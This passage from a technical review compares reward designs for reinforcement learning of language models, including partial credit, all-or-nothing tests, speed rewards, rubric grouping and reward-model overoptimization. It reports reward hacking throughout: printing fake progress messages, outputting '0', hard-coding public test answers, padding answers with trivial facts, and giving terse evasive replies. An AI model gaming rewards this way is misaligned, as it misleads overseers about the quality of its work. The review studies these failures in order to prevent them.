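Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, faced a similar problem with Qwen2.5-3B, which had to write programs that train models for data science competitions. Many of those programs failed before producing a result. A failed program earned −10 plus 0.1 for each step it completed, such as loading the data or training the model. A program that produced a valid submission earned its competition score instead, usually between −1 and 1.

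To track the steps, a frozen copy of the original model inserted print statements into each program, and a pattern search then looked for their output. Yang and colleagues did not let the policy being trained insert the print statements because it could then earn credit for steps it never performed. This safeguard may not be complete, since the policy could still learn to print the expected messages itself, and the search would match those too.

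The sizes of the rewards also help protect against gaming. A program that completes five steps and then crashes earns about −9.5, far below the usual range for a valid submission. Under the *SecureCodeRL* reward, by contrast, printing "0" earns 76% of the maximum. In the three tasks Yang and colleagues plotted, average scores rose faster with progress credit. Without it, runs more often failed to produce any valid submission.

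Withholding partial credit can also lead to shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to find the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment. When only the final score counted, the agent wrote code for the competition's scoring formula and used it to search for phrases, without training a model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of feedback on intermediate steps, because a small model that can't load the training data can still earn reward by finding a way to do without it.

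### Speed as a reward

Speed is a natural candidate for a continuous reward, since one correct program can be faster than another. Chambon and colleagues compared several ways to combine speed with correctness when training their 7-billion-parameter model. The last two columns count a program only if it is correct and ranks among the fastest half, or the fastest 30%, of human solutions:

| Training reward | Correct | Fastest half | Fastest 30% |
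|---|---|---|---|
| correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| two levels: correct and fast, or not | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| three levels: wrong, correct, correct and fast | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| continuous speed score for correct programs | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| correctness and speed added together | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on the reward for speed alone collapsed completely, probably because a program that exits immediately is very fast. Adding the two rewards together had a milder version of the same flaw, because fast but wrong programs still earned credit.

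Only correct programs could earn the continuous speed score, so it did not damage correctness, but the policy learned less about speed from it than from the two-level reward. Chambon and colleagues attribute this to noise in the timings, which coarser levels partly filter out. Rerunning the same program on the computers that also ran the training changed its rank among human solutions by 41 percentile points on average. The team therefore timed programs on dedicated servers, where ranks changed by about three points.

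Apart from any effect of noise, the continuous version may have rewarded the policy too little for moving from moderately fast to very fast programs. It gave a correct program between 0 and 1 depending on speed, and a wrong one −1. Narrowing the range for correct programs to between 0.5 and 1 lowered the share in the fastest half further, from 24.3% to 21.4%. The two-level reward also had the advantage of using a cutoff like those in the evaluation.

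### All-or-nothing tests in DeepCoder

The developers of DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model released in 2025, chose from the start not to give partial credit. The Decoder reports that a program earned reward only if it passed every test, or the 15 hardest if the problem had many. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this keeps the model from learning to print memorized answers to public tests or to handle only simple cases.

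If three of a problem's 15 tests appear in its description, a program that prints those three answers earns 0.2 when the reward is the fraction of tests passed, but nothing under DeepCoder's rule. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw this kind of hard-coding in practice.

Luo, Tan and colleagues, who developed DeepCoder, report that training raised its LiveCodeBench score from 53.0% to 60.6%. They had also removed any problem whose official solution failed a test, which matters more under an all-or-nothing reward because one faulty test can leave a correct program with no reward. The improvement came from the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the reward rule contributed.

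### Whole answers and separate facts

A more direct comparison comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which also tested long answers. Its pass/fail reward works in two steps:

1. A search finds passages relevant to the answer in web pages collected in advance.
2. A language model compares the whole answer with those passages. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

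The continuous alternative, VeriScore, splits an answer into separate claims and rewards the share that the documents support. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers the trained model's answers to a fixed set of answers:

| Training reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| judge's rating of overall quality, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 55.0 |
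| share of claims supported (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| no contradiction in the whole answer | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Both factuality rewards made answers more accurate, but VeriScore also made them much less useful. The researchers found that the policy had learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to replace details with obvious generalities. For example, an answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 0.8, and adding ten trivial truths raises the score to 18/20 = 0.9 without correcting either mistake. Under the pass/fail reward, the same padding doesn't raise the score because the false claims remain.

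After pass/fail training, biographies contained 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.6 instead of 8.8), so the policy mostly removed errors. The runs may not have followed the same stopping rule, which complicates the comparison. The researchers planned to stop training once any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, but VeriScore's AlpacaEval result is 23% below the starting point.

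In further tests, a two-level reward was not enough by itself. When the researchers turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5, answers still became less useful, since padding can lift an answer over the threshold as well as raise a continuous score. They also had the original verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead of pass/fail, and the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. This second test comes closest to changing only the scale, and the coarser pass/fail scale did better.

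*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also describes a policy that gamed the pass/fail reward. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, the policy wrote very short answers that said little. Such answers pass more often because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, ten claims are all right only 60% of the time. Tripling the penalty stopped this behavior.

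### Requiring every criterion

A rubric-based reward can likewise require complete success or give credit for each part. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for following instructions with several requirements. The all-or-nothing reward gave the best overall score (58.1), the fraction of criteria met gave the worst (53.6), and an equal mixture of the two gave 55.7. The paper suggests that the strict reward makes the model work on every criterion instead of a subset. It also notes that instruction-following benchmarks use the same all-or-nothing standard, which favors a policy trained on it.

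*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) helps explain when partial credit slows learning. In its experiments, Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two constraints at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. The two rewards tended to work equally well when the model began with similar success on both constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the model could learn both faster with the all-or-nothing reward.

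Suppose one answer in a group of eight satisfies both constraints, five satisfy only the easy one, and two satisfy neither. GRPO gives these advantages:

| Answer satisfies | With partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| both constraints | +1.88 | +2.65 |
| only the easy one | +0.21 | −0.38 |
| neither | −1.46 | −0.38 |

Partial credit reinforces answers that skip the hard constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward discourages them.

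Strict rewards fail when complete success is too rare. If an answer has an independent 70% chance of meeting each of ten constraints, it meets them all only 2.8% of the time. About 80% of groups of eight then contain no success and provide GRPO with no learning signal. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) addresses this problem by deleting the unmet constraints from a failed answer's instruction, so that the answer becomes a complete success at an easier task. This adds successes to the training data without rewarding incomplete work.

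### Grouping criteria

A reward can also fall between crediting each criterion separately and requiring all of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a standard weighted sum of criteria as the reward. It then sorted the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one phase of care, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Each group also had a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that canceled the group's credit.

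| Training reward | Rubric score | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The physicians' criteria, which were not used in training, test whether an answer gets the important decision right for that patient. After training on the weighted sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. After training with grouped criteria, the model gave an answer half as long that met both.

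Grouping changes which criterion is most worth improving. If an answer meets criterion j with probability p_j, independently of the others, the benefit of raising p_i within a group is proportional to the probability that the answer meets all the rest:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} \propto \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

A policy might meet two easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. If the reward is an equally weighted sum of the three, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the average reward. If the three form a single group instead, the same improvement adds 0.081 for the hard criterion and only 0.018 for an easy one.

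Grouping the original criteria without rewording them or adding failure clauses recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed incomplete rubrics for a similar decline, but here part of the loss came from how the criteria were added up. Even the full method left the model well below its untrained score, so incomplete criteria may explain some of the rest. A language model, not doctors, scored the answers against the physicians' criteria.

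### High scores that stop meaning quality

Developers sometimes limit a reward because its highest values are unreliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this problem in reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of them to train smaller reward models. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

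The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well, where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. With best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at distance d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^{α/β − 1}. Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score. In this setup, penalizing drift from the starting model acted like stopping early and did not improve the best gold score for a given amount of drift.

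These reward models gave continuous scores, so exact ties should have been rare, yet the policies still exploited the models. Random error in the scores can't fully explain the decline in gold score. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the score is their sum, an answer that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better in true quality on average, so the noise shrinks the gain but doesn't reverse it. As Gao and colleagues point out, the decline therefore requires another kind of error, such as a reward model that is systematically wrong about unusual answers.

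### Ceilings and sigmoid rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested ways to reduce the incentive to reach such high scores. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, which uses a second model, called the critic, to predict future reward. When they capped each score at a fixed value, lower caps reduced the reward model's score but raised the policy's win rate against the starting model.

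Their preferred method compares the answer's score r with the score r_ref of a reference answer from the starting model:

$$r' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.50. A lead of 2 points earns 0.88, and a lead of 5 earns 0.993, so the next point adds only 0.004. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting model after one pass through the training data:

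| Reward | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| starting model, for comparison | 50.0% | 899 |
| original score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The clipped reward probably failed because its limits moved. As the policy's scores rose, the running mean and the ceiling rose too, so the policy could always earn more reward.

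The sigmoid mainly prevented the collapse and had little effect on a run's best win rate. The policy stays good for longer, so developers have more time to stop training, and they can decide when by watching for the reward curve to level off. In a small check with a different dataset, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers and preferred the sigmoid-trained policy's answer 70.0% and 71.5% of the time. A language model judge preferred it at a similar rate, 68.5%. Not every model needs this protection, since Qwen3-4B showed no clear collapse even with the original score.

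The benefit was also smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid helps mostly by keeping the critic stable, and GRPO has no critic. Another possible reason is that GRPO's normalization can magnify the small reward differences the sigmoid leaves. If seven answers score 5 points above the reference and an eighth scores 6 above, the eighth's sigmoid reward is only 0.004 higher, but its advantage is still +2.65. A hard ceiling at 5 would make all eight advantages zero.

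### What a ceiling costs

A ceiling removes the incentive to chase unreliable scores, but it also ties every answer above it. The theoretical model from *Chasing the Tail*, with the same weak drift penalty as before, shows both effects. Suppose the grader gives full marks to every output that would otherwise score above a cutoff. The average quality after training is then:

| Grader's original ranking | No ceiling | Full marks above 0.9 | Full marks above 0.5 |
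|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| top tenth reversed | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| top half reversed | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

A reward ceiling helps most when it is set at the point where scores become misleading. A ceiling set too low hides real improvements, while one set too high leaves most of the misleading scores in place. Developers rarely know the right point in advance, and it can change as the policy produces different kinds of output.

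Even a well-placed ceiling doesn't penalize an answer that has fooled the grader. Suppose an honest answer scores 4 and a padded, worse one scores 8. A ceiling of 5 still favors the padded answer. A ceiling of 4 gives both the same reward, which removes the incentive to pad but doesn't favor the honest answer.

### When another level helps

Whether an extra reward level helps depends largely on what a policy must do to reach it. In *Agnostics*, a policy could reach it just by printing "0". In the speed experiment, a program had to be correct to earn the middle level, and the three-level reward performed almost as well as the two-level one. Progress credit for machine learning programs is an intermediate case, because loading the data is necessary for most solutions, but a policy could fake the message that reports it.

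Giving extra credit only when the result is correct closes many of these shortcuts. *LongTraceRL* (2026) tested this on questions about long documents. Its rubric reward normally went only to correct answers. When wrong answers could earn it too, the average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the policy tended to list relevant-looking names from the documents. The combined reward still ended higher, because wrong answers now contributed to it. However, requiring a correct result gives no help on tasks the policy never solves, where partial credit is most useful.

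Developers can look for cheap steps before training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how much each reward changed, in points:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
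| delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, so only larger differences are informative. Under the weighted sum, removing an answer's most important advice and adding one medical term could still raise its reward by about six points, if the effects of the two edits are additive. The failure clauses penalized the unnecessary test, but naming an item still raised the reward slightly.

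This check needs no training run, but it covers only the shortcuts that someone thinks to try. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues read what the policy wrote during training and found the programs that printed "0" that way.
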